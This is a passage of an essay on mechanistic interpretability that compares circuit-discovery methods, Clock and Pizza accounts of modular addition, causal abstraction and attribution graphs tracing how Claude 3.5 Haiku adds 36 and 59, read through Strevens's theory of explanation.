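| x, y | Unit 1: max(0, x − y) | Unit 2: max(0, y − x) | Unit 3: max(0, x + y) | Unit 4: max(0, x + y − 1) | Total | Answer |
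|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A set of units is a sufficient circuit if the network still gives the right answer for all four inputs when the other units are set to zero. Of the 16 possible sets, six are sufficient: units 1 and 2, units 3 and 4, three of the four sets of three units, and the whole network.

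The two smallest circuits work differently. Units 1 and 2 compare the inputs, since each is on only when one particular input exceeds the other. Unit 3 counts how many inputs are on, and unit 4 cancels the count if both are. Both pairs give the correct output for every input, so neither faithfulness nor size gives us a reason to prefer one over the other.

Even a single circuit can have more than one interpretation. We could say that unit 3 counts the inputs, or that it detects whether at least one is on.

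### Starting from an algorithm

So far we have found a circuit first and then interpreted it. Researchers also start with a candidate algorithm and look for the parts of the network that carry it out. *Evaluating Explanations* describes the usual standard for success. We divide the network's variables into groups, assign each group to a step in the algorithm, and check that changing a group affects the network in the same way that changing its step would affect the algorithm.

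Two different algorithms meet this standard in the four-unit network:

- Check whether at least one input is on and whether both are. Answer 1 if the first is true and the second is false.
- Work out in two separate ways whether exactly one input is on. Answer 1 if either calculation says so.

For the first algorithm, units 1, 2 and 3 together represent "at least one", because their sum is 2 whenever any input is on. Unit 4 represents "both". We can test this by running the network on (1, 0) and giving unit 4 the value it has on (1, 1). The algorithm should now output 0, since "both" has been set to true. The network's total is 2 − 2 = 0, so it also outputs 0. For the second algorithm, units 1 and 2 do one calculation and units 3 and 4 do the other. Both algorithms pass every test of this kind.

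They don't contradict each other, because they describe the same sum and differ only in whether they group unit 3 with units 1 and 2 or with unit 4. The second algorithm also fits the network in two ways, since we can match either pair of units to either calculation.

Exhaustive searches of small trained networks have also found several circuits for one behaviour, several interpretations of one circuit, several algorithms that fit one network, and several places in a network where one algorithm fits. Large networks have too many subsets of components to search exhaustively. Four units have 16 subsets, whereas the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³. Our knowledge of larger networks is therefore piecemeal. For example, Wang and colleagues found that on the name-completion task, circuits of 26 and 13 heads both came close to the full network's performance.

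### Minimal circuits and smallest circuits

Requiring that a circuit contain nothing unnecessary does not guarantee a unique circuit. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, distinguish two versions of this requirement. A circuit is minimal if no smaller set of its own neurons would also be sufficient. It has minimum size if no sufficient circuit in the network is smaller. A network can have many minimal circuits of different sizes, and it can have more than one circuit of minimum size, as the four-unit network does.

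*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four grades of minimality. Its example is a network with six parts that outputs 1 if an odd number of the parts are on. Part 1 copies y, parts 2 and 3 each copy x, parts 4 and 5 each compute the exclusive-or of x and y, and part 6 is always off. Parts 2 and 3 cancel out, as do parts 4 and 5, so the network outputs y.

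| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one part is such that removing it breaks the circuit | All six parts |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks the circuit | Parts 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of parts breaks the circuit | Parts 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer parts | Part 1 |

Parts 1, 2 and 3 show why it isn't enough to try removing one part at a time. If we remove only part 2, nothing cancels part 3, and the circuit fails. It also fails if we remove only part 3, but it still works if we remove both.

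The order of removal causes a further problem for algorithms that test each part once, as ACDC does with connections. Suppose we start with unit 4 of the exclusive-or network. We can't remove it, because on (1, 1) nothing else cancels unit 3. We can then remove unit 3, but not unit 1 or unit 2. Unit 4 now has nothing to cancel, but it stays in the circuit because the algorithm doesn't test it again. Hadad and colleagues avoid this by repeating the pass until no single part can be removed. The number of tests then grows with the square of the number of parts, and the result may still be only locally minimal.

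### Which searches are intractable

Adolfi and colleagues show that many of these searches are NP-hard for multilayer perceptrons. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists think none exists.

Finding a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-hard even for one input. Finding one that matches the network on every possible input is probably harder still. Limiting the number of layers doesn't make the problem easy, and no efficient method can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size. Counting the sufficient circuits is also intractable, so we usually can't find out how many alternatives a circuit has. Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether finding a minimal circuit is hard when there is no limit on its size.

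A quasi-minimal circuit is easy to find. If we remove a network's parts one by one, the network works at the start but not at the end, so some removal must break it. We can find such a removal by binary search, first testing the network with half its parts gone and then halving the remaining range after each test. A network with a million parts needs about 20 tests. But we know only that one part of the resulting circuit matters, and the rest may be superfluous.

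Adolfi and colleagues think this explains why ACDC sometimes gives interesting results. ACDC runs so quickly that it probably doesn't solve the hard problems, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which can look much like better ones. The hardness results are for the worst case, and trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, but they say the evidence so far suggests otherwise.

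The results are less of a problem for Strevens than for researchers who want the smallest circuit. His account doesn't require the shortest causal model, and he treats explanations as facts in the world, which could exist even if nobody could find them efficiently.

### Proving that a circuit works

Hadad and colleagues prove that a circuit's output stays within a set distance of the whole network's across a continuous range of inputs or replacement values, whereas ordinary ablation tests only a limited sample of them. They place a copy of the circuit beside the network and use a verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's outputs, to bound the difference between the two.

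They prove two kinds of robustness. In the first, the input can vary slightly around each sample image, while everything outside the circuit stays at zero. In the second, the image stays the same, and everything outside the circuit can take any set of values that it would have for some input in a continuous range. They also checked circuits found by the usual methods, using small networks that classify images or process them for another task:

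| Image set | Sampled inputs: robust to input changes | Zero ablation: robust to changes outside the circuit | Mean ablation: robust to changes outside the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5% | 46.4% | 33.3% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 58.0% | 55.7% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 38.0% | 40.5% |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 57.1% | 63.3% |

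The circuits found with proofs were robust every time and about the same size as those found by the ordinary method, but they took much longer to find. For handwritten digits, finding a circuit with proven robustness to input changes took about ten minutes, compared with a third of a second for the ordinary method. Verifiers can't yet handle the largest models.

The second kind of robustness comes closer to Strevens's elimination than zero or mean ablation does, because it lets the rest of the network vary within a range. Hadad and colleagues don't mention Strevens, but his test also has the property they call monotonicity, which means that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Logical entailment is monotonic, since a valid derivation stays valid if we add another premise. Under ordinary ablation, though, adding parts can make a faithful circuit unfaithful. For example,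 units 1 and 2 compute exclusive-or correctly, but if we add unit 3 without unit 4, the circuit gets (1, 1) wrong.

With a monotonic test, one pass of deletion reaches a subset-minimal circuit, because if we could remove a set of parts at the end, we could have removed each of them when we first tried. Hadad and colleagues prove that requiring both kinds of robustness gives a monotonic test, provided that the range for the rest of the network covers the range of inputs and that any values its parts can take separately can also occur together. The four-unit network doesn't meet the last condition, because unit 4 is never on when unit 3 is at 0.

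Researchers can sometimes also prove that a circuit is the smallest possible. They look for blocking sets, which are groups of parts from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. If the smallest collection containing a part from each blocking set has ten parts, no faithful circuit can have fewer than ten. In some runs, the circuit left by deletion matched this lower bound.

A stricter test may leave only one circuit, but only by preventing us from pruning anything. Suppose a circuit in the four-unit network must give the right answer on all four inputs, even when the units outside it take the values they have on any other input. The circuit of units 1 and 2 now fails, because on (0, 0) the network wrongly answers 1 if unit 3 has the value it takes on (1, 0). Every other circuit except the whole network fails in a similar way.

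### Several kernels for one answer

If a network has several sufficient circuits, that need not be a problem for Strevens, since his account allows one event to have several explanatory kernels. His procedure may also combine circuits that pruning leaves separate. Suppose we want to explain why the exclusive-or network answered 1 on (1, 0). We can start with these statements:

1. Unit 1 had the value 1.
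2. Unit 2 had the value 0.
3. Unit 3 had the value 1.
4. Unit 4 had the value 0.
5. No unit can have a negative value, and the network answers 1 if units 1, 2 and 3 minus twice unit 4 come to more than 0.5.

We can delete statement 2, since unit 2 could only have raised the total. We can then delete either statement 1 or statement 3, but not both. Statement 4 has to stay, because unit 4 could otherwise have reversed the answer. The pruned circuit of units 1 and 2 omits unit 4 only because zero ablation sets that unit's output to zero.

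Deletion therefore gives two models, as it did with the two guards' scimitars. We can combine them by replacing statements 1 and 3 with the single weaker statement "units 1 and 3 added up to at least 1". The combined model is more general than either of the two and is true of the actual run.

Whether Strevens would accept the combined model depends on cohesion. Unit 1 responds to a difference between the inputs and unit 3 to their sum, so we might regard them as two kinds of process. In that case there are two kernels, and both are true. We can't use physics to decide whether the processes differ in kind, because all four units do the same physical sort of thing: they add, subtract and cut off negative values. We would need a standard of similarity between computations.

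Without the cohesion requirement, we could keep weakening the model until it contained only the claim that the total was more than 0.5, which adds little to the fact that the network answered 1.

Generality is more helpful for choosing between interpretations of a single unit. Unit 3 counts the inputs that are on, since its value is 1 when one is on and 2 when both are. But if we swap these two values and leave the other units alone, the network's answers stay the same. The count, like the exact weight of a cannonball, therefore makes no difference to the outcome, so Strevens should prefer the weaker description that unit 3 detects whether at least one input is on.

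The last constraint is that an explanation must be true of what the network did. Ayonrinde and Jaburi include a similar requirement in their definition of mechanistic interpretability in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). They want explanations that refer to real parts of the model, as opposed to explanations that aid understanding through idealizations that may not match reality. If we describe units 1 and 2 as though units 3 and 4 were inactive, our description is false for three of the four inputs. We can correct it by saying only that units 3 and 4 didn't change the answer. The constraint doesn't eliminate either circuit, because both are at work.

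Strevens's account requires kernels to be true, so it can't accept two incompatible algorithms as kernels. *Evaluating Explanations* reports a possible case, in which Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues gave apparently valid explanations of the same model but proposed inconsistent mechanisms. Strevens's account doesn't tell us which explanation to reject, because his procedure starts from a true causal model, and researchers often don't know which causal model is true.

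### Choosing by explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi address this problem in *Evaluating Explanations*. They propose to choose between explanations by their virtues, which they define as properties that reliably indicate truth. They collect these from four traditions in the philosophy of science. The three that they consider most important for choosing are:

- **Simplicity.** This could mean positing fewer things, having a shorter description, or being the output of a shorter computer program. These measures can rank explanations differently.
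- **Fruitfulness.** The explanation should succeed on data that nobody had when they devised it.
- **Being hard to vary.** No small change to the explanation should improve its balance of accuracy and complexity. In symbols, the explanation should be at a local maximum of log A − k, where A is the probability it gives to the observed data and k is its complexity.

In the exclusive-or network, the two pairs of units tie on the first virtue if we measure it by counting units. Both pairs are also hard to vary, because removing a unit makes either pair inaccurate and adding one makes it needlessly complex. An explanation only has to be better than its close variants to be hard to vary, so several rival explanations can have this virtue at once.

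We can test fruitfulness with inputs other than 0 and 1. On (0.5, 0.5), the network outputs 1. Units 3 and 4 as a pair also output 1, but units 1 and 2 give a total of 0 and so output 0. On (2, 0), the network again outputs 1, but this time units 1 and 2 output 1 and units 3 and 4 output 0. Neither pair predicts the network's output on both new inputs, so the test favours an explanation that includes all four units, even though simplicity would have led us to leave out two of them.

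A more general reason to doubt that simplicity indicates truth here is that training rewards a network for right answers and may leave it with two mechanisms where one would do. The simplest explanation that fits the network's answers could then be an incomplete account of how it reaches them.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend compact proofs, a method that tests accuracy and simplicity together. Researchers turn an explanation into a proof that the network's accuracy is at least a certain amount. They could always run the network on every input instead, which gives an exact result but usually makes the proof very long. A good explanation should make the proof much shorter without weakening the guarantee too much. Exclusive-or has only four inputs, so an explanation barely shortens the proof. No one yet knows how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger models.

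Ayonrinde and Jaburi also think that existing work on circuits is weak on unification, because researchers usually explain one behaviour at a time and rarely say how circuits for related tasks fit together. A unifying explanation covers many observations at once. Unification resembles Strevens's generality, but he doesn't treat generality as evidence. We need something like Ayonrinde and Jaburi's virtues to judge which of two incompatible mechanisms a network uses. Strevens's standards apply afterwards, once we have a true account of the mechanism and want to know how much of it to leave out.

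## Modular addition and whether two networks share an explanation

The exclusive-or network has two mechanisms for one task. We can also ask whether two separate networks do the same task in the same way, so that one explanation covers both. Researchers have disagreed about this for modular addition, the way we add hours on a clock. A three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12.

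Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add modulo 59, as if on a clock with 59 hours. Each network receives two numbers, a and b, and scores each of the 59 possible answers.

### Adding angles

Each hour on an ordinary clock takes up 30°. The number 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. These add up to 390°, which is a full turn plus 30°, the position of 1. Neel Nanda and colleagues reported in 2023 that trained transformers do modular addition this way, using trigonometry. Zhong and colleagues call the method the Clock algorithm:

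1. Represent a as the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle, and b as (cos wb, sin wb). Here w is 2πk/59, and k is a whole number called the frequency.
2. Multiply the coordinates to get the point for the sum. For example, cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb.
3. Give each candidate answer c the score cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is the right answer.

The frequency, k, is the number of places around the circle from one number to the next. If k is 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.994. If k is 17, the neighbours score −0.24, but the numbers seven away score 0.994, because seven jumps of 17 places make two full turns plus one place. A network can avoid such near-ties by adding up the scores from several frequencies. An answer that is off by seven scores 0.994 at frequency 17 but −0.62 at frequency 3. Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight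 frequencies.

### Averaging points

The Clock algorithm has to multiply numbers that depend on a by numbers that depend on b. An attention head can do this, because it multiplies vectors by weights that depend on the input. When Zhong and colleagues fixed these weights so that the heads could only average, the networks still learned to add. They concluded that these networks used a different method, the Pizza algorithm, which replaces the multiplication with an average of the two points.

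On an ordinary clock, 10 and 3 add up to 1, and so do 12 and 1, and 6 and 7. On the clock face, the midpoints between the two numbers in each pair all lie on one line through the centre. Pairs with a different total have midpoints on a different line. A network can therefore compute the total from which line the midpoint is on, or, if we picture the clock face as a pizza, from which slice it is in.

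The midpoint is cos(w(a − b)/2) times the point (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)). The line through the centre and the midpoint depends on a + b, and the midpoint's distance from the centre depends on a − b. To get the full angle w(a + b), the network has to double the midpoint's angle. It can do this approximately with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The score for answer c is then |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c).

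This is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between a and b. The factor is 0 for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8 on an ordinary clock. Every such pair has its midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint doesn't determine their total. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but the scores for nearly opposite pairs are weak.

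Zhong and colleagues used these differences to test which algorithm each network had learned:

| Measurement | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| How similarly the scores respond to small changes in a's point and b's (1 means identically) | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Variation in the right answer's score among pairs with the same difference, relative to all pairs | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy when the network keeps only its three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

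A network that averages the two points should respond the same way to a change in either, whereas in a product the effect of changing one number depends on the other. The results in the table therefore suggest that the network with fixed attention uses Pizza and the one with ordinary attention uses Clock. After Zhong and colleagues reduced the fixed-attention network to a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula for 75%.

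### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both kinds of network use the same abstract algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us split a modular sum into smaller ones. To add 10 and 3 on a clock, for example, we can first find the remainder of the sum after division by 3, which is 1. The possible answers are then 1, 4, 7 and 10. The remainder after division by 4 is also 1, which allows only 1, 5 and 9. The answer is therefore 1, the only number on both lists.

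This doesn't work directly for 59, because 59 is prime. But a neuron with frequency 17 can still narrow down the answer. It responds most strongly to a group of numbers that are close together on its circle, such as the right answer and the numbers 7 and 14 away from it. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. A neuron with frequency 3 responds most strongly to a different group, whose numbers are 20 apart. The right answer is the number that all the groups share.

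They prove that if a network picks its frequencies at random, the number it needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. If each frequency contributes at most one point, then by their formula five frequencies are enough for modulus 59 to give the right answer a lead of at least half a point with 90% probability. For modulus 590, seven are enough. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly logarithmically.

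To test whether the networks work this way, McCracken and colleagues replaced first-layer neurons with simple waves of the form cos(wa + p) + cos(wb + q), where p and q are constants. The networks usually kept their accuracy, whether Zhong and colleagues would have classed them as Clock or Pizza. In deeper transformers, the later layers also needed waves in a + b.

McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to a search procedure that programmers can write in several ways, so the Clock and Pizza circuits could still differ in how they implement it. In a follow-up, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, largely the same group (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) rejects even that difference. They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network trained by Zhong and colleagues, and in each they looked at the inputs to a group of neurons that shared a frequency. Two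 coordinates accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points filled a disc, as the midpoints in the Pizza algorithm do. They found the same pattern across hundreds of networks they trained themselves, and concluded that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

This isn't an independent check, and Zhong and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply. The two groups also measured different things. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues rely mainly on the inputs to neurons, whereas the measurements in the table are of the network's final scores. Even if both kinds of network start from a disc, we still need to know why the scores depend so much less on the difference between a and b when attention is ordinary.

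### Whether the mechanisms are contiguous

Strevens's account allows a single abstract explanation to cover both algorithms if they are cohesive, meaning that they form one connected family of processes. Otherwise, "the network used Clock or Pizza" fails as a single explanation, just as "a rock or a sonic boom" does. Neither Strevens nor these researchers discuss whether the two algorithms are cohesive.

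We can easily connect Clock and Pizza by a path with no gaps, using a network that runs both algorithms and mixes their scores. If we start with Clock alone and gradually increase Pizza's share until only Pizza is left, the right answer has the highest score at every stage. But halfway along, both processes are running at once, as when a rock and a boom hit the window together, so this path doesn't show that they are one kind of process.

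Zhong and colleagues made a similar path by training networks whose attention was partly fixed. As they reduced the fixed part, the networks changed fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock. They suggest that some networks near the boundary are hybrids, in which some circles work as Clock and others as Pizza. A hybrid combines two processes, so it isn't evidence of a process halfway between them.

The abstract algorithm is a better candidate for a shared explanation because it gives a single reason why both kinds of network succeed. Each frequency narrows down the answer, and only the right answer fits them all. The algorithm black-boxes how each neuron finds its group of numbers, as the predator and prey equations black-box hunting. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, neurons in both networks find their groups in much the same way.

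The shared explanation explains only why the networks get the right answer. It doesn't explain why a Pizza network with a single circle fails when the two inputs are nearly opposite on that circle. We need the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| to explain that failure, so the difference between the algorithms becomes a difference-maker.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found a clearer case of different internal shapes. When they gave a network the points for a and b side by side, instead of adding or averaging them, the inputs to its neurons formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. A torus has holes, unlike a disc, so by this test they differ in kind. Yet we can flatten the torus into the disc by gradually shrinking two of its four dimensions to nothing. So we could say there is a break between the two shapes, because the holes suddenly disappear, or that there is none, because the points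 move smoothly. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat the disc as a flattened member of the same family, but Strevens's account doesn't specify which standard to use.

### Measuring similarity between networks

Strevens relies on physics to compare processes. Physics doesn't help us compare two networks, just as it didn't help with the units of the exclusive-or network, so we need a measure of similarity between computations.

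Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose one that works even if nobody knows what algorithm either network uses. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if the same networks can implement both. To estimate this, they proceed roughly as follows:

1. Make variants of each network by changing components that don't affect the behaviour, so that each variant should still use its parent's algorithm.
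2. Measure how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's, and the reverse. A linear map can only rescale coordinates and add them together.
3. Check whether each network is closer to its own variant than to the other network.

If a network is closer to its own variant only about half the time, the measure doesn't distinguish the two networks, and their score is near 1. If it is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0.

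Sun and Toneva tested this on networks built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the built-in algorithms sorted the list and two counted the numbers in it. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms, but 0.01 between sorting and counting. They also compared language models on the name-completion task. GPT-2 models scored highly with one another, as did Pythia models, but the average score between the two families was 0.13. This agrees with earlier work that found different circuits in the two families.

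These scores come in degrees, whereas a set of processes either has a gap in it or doesn't. We could therefore use the measure to show that two sorting algorithms differ but are more alike than a sorting algorithm and a counting algorithm. That is closer to what we need to decide how far to generalise an explanation.

But the result depends on the choice to use linear maps. Sun and Toneva didn't test modular addition, but we can compare the formulas for Clock and Pizza. Over all pairs of inputs, the Pizza midpoint has no correlation with the Clock's point for the sum, so a linear map can't predict either from the other, and the two algorithms look dissimilar. Once the Pizza network has doubled the midpoint's angle, however, a linear map accounts for about 81% of the variation. If we also allowed maps that double angles, the two algorithms would look similar one step earlier.

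So the choice of permitted maps determines which computations count as the same kind, a role Strevens gives to physics. Sun and Toneva say that linear maps aren't essential to their theory, and choose them partly to make the calculations easier. That is a reasonable basis for a practical test, but it doesn't settle which computations really are of the same kind.

### Causal abstraction

The same choice matters when we compare a network with an algorithm instead of another network. *Mechanistic?* describes causal abstraction as the theory that a less detailed causal model can faithfully simplify the true one. This theory provides the formal basis for matching groups of network variables to the steps of an algorithm, as in the exclusive-or example.

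Suppose we think a network adds on a 12-hour clock by first finding the position of the sum and then naming the number there, and that certain activations represent the position. To test this, we run the network on 10 and 3, but replace those activations with their values from a run on 2 and 5. If we are right, the network should answer 7 instead of 1. The proportion of such swaps that give the predicted answer is the interchange intervention accuracy.

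In the strictest version of the theory, each step of the algorithm has a separate set of neurons. But networks often spread information across many neurons, so researchers usually apply a reversible map to a layer's activations and then assign steps to the new coordinates. In principle, the map can be as complicated as we like.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom makes the test empty. If there is no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that does the task, provided that:

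- the possible inputs are countable, as all finite pieces of text are
- no layer loses any information about the input
- some activations in each layer would produce any given output
- the network has enough room to fit the algorithm's steps in order

Roughly, this works because the map itself can do the computing. It can recover the input from the activations, run the algorithm and label the activations with the result. After a swap, it can look up activations that make the rest of the network produce the answer the algorithm requires, so the network passes the test regardless of the method it uses.

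Their experiments went further than the proof, because some of the networks couldn't do the task. One candidate algorithm for name completion first works out which of two orders the names come in. With a non-linear map, it perfectly matched randomly initialised Pythia models, which hadn't been trained at all. In another task, a network saw two pairs of items and had to judge whether the items matched in both pairs or in neither. Linear maps had suggested that information about the two comparisons was harder to find in the third layer than in the first two. With non-linear maps, the candidate algorithm for this task fitted all three layers almost perfectly.

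Philosophers have met this problem before. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses the "triviality" arguments of Hilary Putnam and John Searle, according to which almost any physical system runs almost any program if we can match the system's states to the program's however we like. Many philosophers expected stricter conditions, such as causal ones, to prevent this. Sutter and colleagues show that a causal test isn't enough if the map is unrestricted.

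### Restricting the maps

An unrestricted map creates much the same problem as "a rock or a sonic boom", because it lets us group unrelated activations under one label. Strevens limits such grouping by requiring cohesion, and Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear maps if we have reason to believe the network stores the relevant information linearly.

The linear restriction is much stronger than a contiguity requirement, which only rules out gaps. The linear maps in the experiments can only rotate or reflect a layer's activations, so all distances between activations stay the same. The non-linear maps can also stretch and bend them, but they are continuous and reversible, so they cannot create gaps in a region that has none. Requiring only contiguity would therefore still allow the maps that made an untrained network fit. As with Billy's delayed rock, contiguity is too easy to satisfy,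 and we need a standard of distance.

Linear maps have some basis in how networks work, because a neuron responds to a weighted sum of its inputs and so can directly pick up anything that a linear map can isolate. Rubenstein says something similar about the trained pigeon, for which two cards are alike if its visual system responds to them alike. On this view, two activations are similar in the way that matters if the next layer responds to them alike, and this similarity doesn't have to come from physics.

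This doesn't fully justify the restriction. Several layers together can use information that no single neuron can read, and Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly. They also found that the accuracy of linear maps rose during training at roughly the same time as the model learned name completion, which makes linear maps look more trustworthy. But they admit they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument, and the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network.

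Strevens's account can exclude some of these matches in other ways. An untrained network doesn't complete names correctly, so there is no successful behaviour to explain, however well an algorithm fits. When a network does succeed, every step in the derivation must correspond to a link in the actual causal process. If the map performs the computation, the steps happen in the researcher's analysis and not in the network.

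It may be hard to tell when this has happened, since even a legitimate map performs some computation. One practical check is to test the map on inputs that weren't used to choose it. When Sutter and colleagues tested their name-completion map on sentences with new names, its accuracy was low. A map that works only for the names used to choose it can't support an explanation of how the network completes names in general.

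## Adding 36 and 59 and the grouping of features

Sutter and colleagues started with proposed algorithms and looked for them in a network. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have tried to trace how a model reaches an answer without proposing an algorithm first. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains their method, which produces a diagram called an attribution graph. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024. One of its examples is how Haiku adds 36 and 59.

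### A more readable substitute

Gao and colleagues trained sparse networks to avoid neurons with several unrelated roles. Such neurons probably arise when a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Ameisen and colleagues instead keep the original model and train a second network to imitate its MLP layers. The second network's units are called features, and ideally each responds to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 6.

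The method builds on work such as *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), which used substitutes called transcoders to imitate what an MLP layer does to its input. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Training brings the substitute's outputs closer to those of the real MLP layers and penalises active features, so that most stay inactive. The largest substitute for Haiku has 30 million features, and on average about 235 are active at each token.

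The imitation is far from perfect. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers in a smaller research model with imitations, the model's most likely next token stayed the same for only half of the test prompts, a set that excluded easy ones.

To study a single prompt, they therefore build a closer copy, the local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and copy its attention weights and the factors it uses to rescale activations. They then add an error term wherever the features' output differs from the original's. For example, if an MLP layer outputs 10 and the features give 8, the error term is 2. With these corrections, the copy matches every activation of the original on that prompt.

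### Tracing and pruning the graph

Once the attention weights and rescaling factors are fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions. Feature s contributes a × w to feature t, where a is the activation of s and w is the total strength of the direct routes from s to t. If a is 3 and w is 0.5, the contribution is 1.5. Feature t switches on if the contributions to it add up to more than a threshold. The attribution graph shows each contribution as an edge between two nodes, which can be features, input tokens, error terms or possible outputs.

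Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph:

1. Ignore whether each contribution is positive or negative, and rescale the contributions into each node so that they add up to 1. Call the resulting matrix A.
2. Calculate A + A² + A³ + …, which adds up the influence of one node on another along routes of every length.
3. Rank the nodes by their influence on the output, and keep the top ones that together account for about 80% of it.
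4. Prune the edges between these nodes in a similar way, keeping about 98% of the remaining influence.

Suppose half of an output's input comes from feature B, and 40% of B's input comes from feature A. A's influence on the output through B is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues measure the cost with a completeness score, which estimates how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features that remain in the graph. Pruned nodes count as errors. The default setting usually lowers the score by about 20%. For a prompt that asks for an acronym, the results were:

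| Influence kept when pruning nodes | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score of 0.70 measures influence within the graph, so it doesn't mean that a model with only those 55 nodes would get 70% of answers right. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, ablated everything outside their circuit and measured what the circuit could do alone.

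The algorithm ignores signs, so it can also keep a feature that strongly opposes the model's answer. Strevens's procedure would keep only the condition that the opposition wasn't too strong, as with the negative name movers in GPT-2.

### Two paths to 95

The prompt is "calc: 36+59=". To interpret the features, Ameisen and colleagues plotted when each one is active across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The graph has two main paths, along with one of intermediate precision:

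- **Size.** Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for that combination, which activates a feature for sums near 92.
- **Last digit.** Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

If the estimate of the size is precise enough, 95 is the only answer that fits both.

Ameisen and colleagues call the features for combinations lookup table features, because they work like entries in a memorised addition table. The model needs this intermediate step because one feature can't detect a sum directly from the two numbers. Suppose a feature receives f(a) from the first number and g(b) from the second, and switches on when their total passes a threshold. If it switches on for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, then f(1) + g(4) and f(2) + g(3) are both above the threshold. The totals f(1) + g(3) and f(2) + g(4) add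 up to the same amount as those two, so at least one of them must also be above the threshold, and the feature would wrongly switch on for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. Yet the graph for this longer prompt contained the same features as before. Haiku's account is correct arithmetic and entails the right answer, but if the graph is right, the steps Haiku described don't correspond to the process that produced the answer, so the account fails Strevens's requirement of causal entailment.

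### Testing the paths

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph on Haiku itself, as opposed to the substitute. They set groups of features to the negative of their original values:

| Features suppressed | Result |
|---|---|
| A number ends in 6 | The last-digit path weakens, the size path stays mostly intact, and Haiku answers 98 |
| A number ends in 9 | Haiku answers 91 |
| A number is near 30, or near 59 | The size path weakens, and the last-digit path stays intact |
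| Lookup for 6 and 9 | Haiku's answers spread over a range of about 5 |
| The sum ends in 95 | The answers spread more widely |

These results support the claim that the two paths are largely separate, but they are less useful for predicting exact answers. Suppressing 6 gives the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but it gives 91.

The feature for 6 and 9 also works outside written sums. In one text, Haiku has to give the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1995. The feature is active because the volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal began, 1959, ends in 9. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, Haiku predicted 1998.

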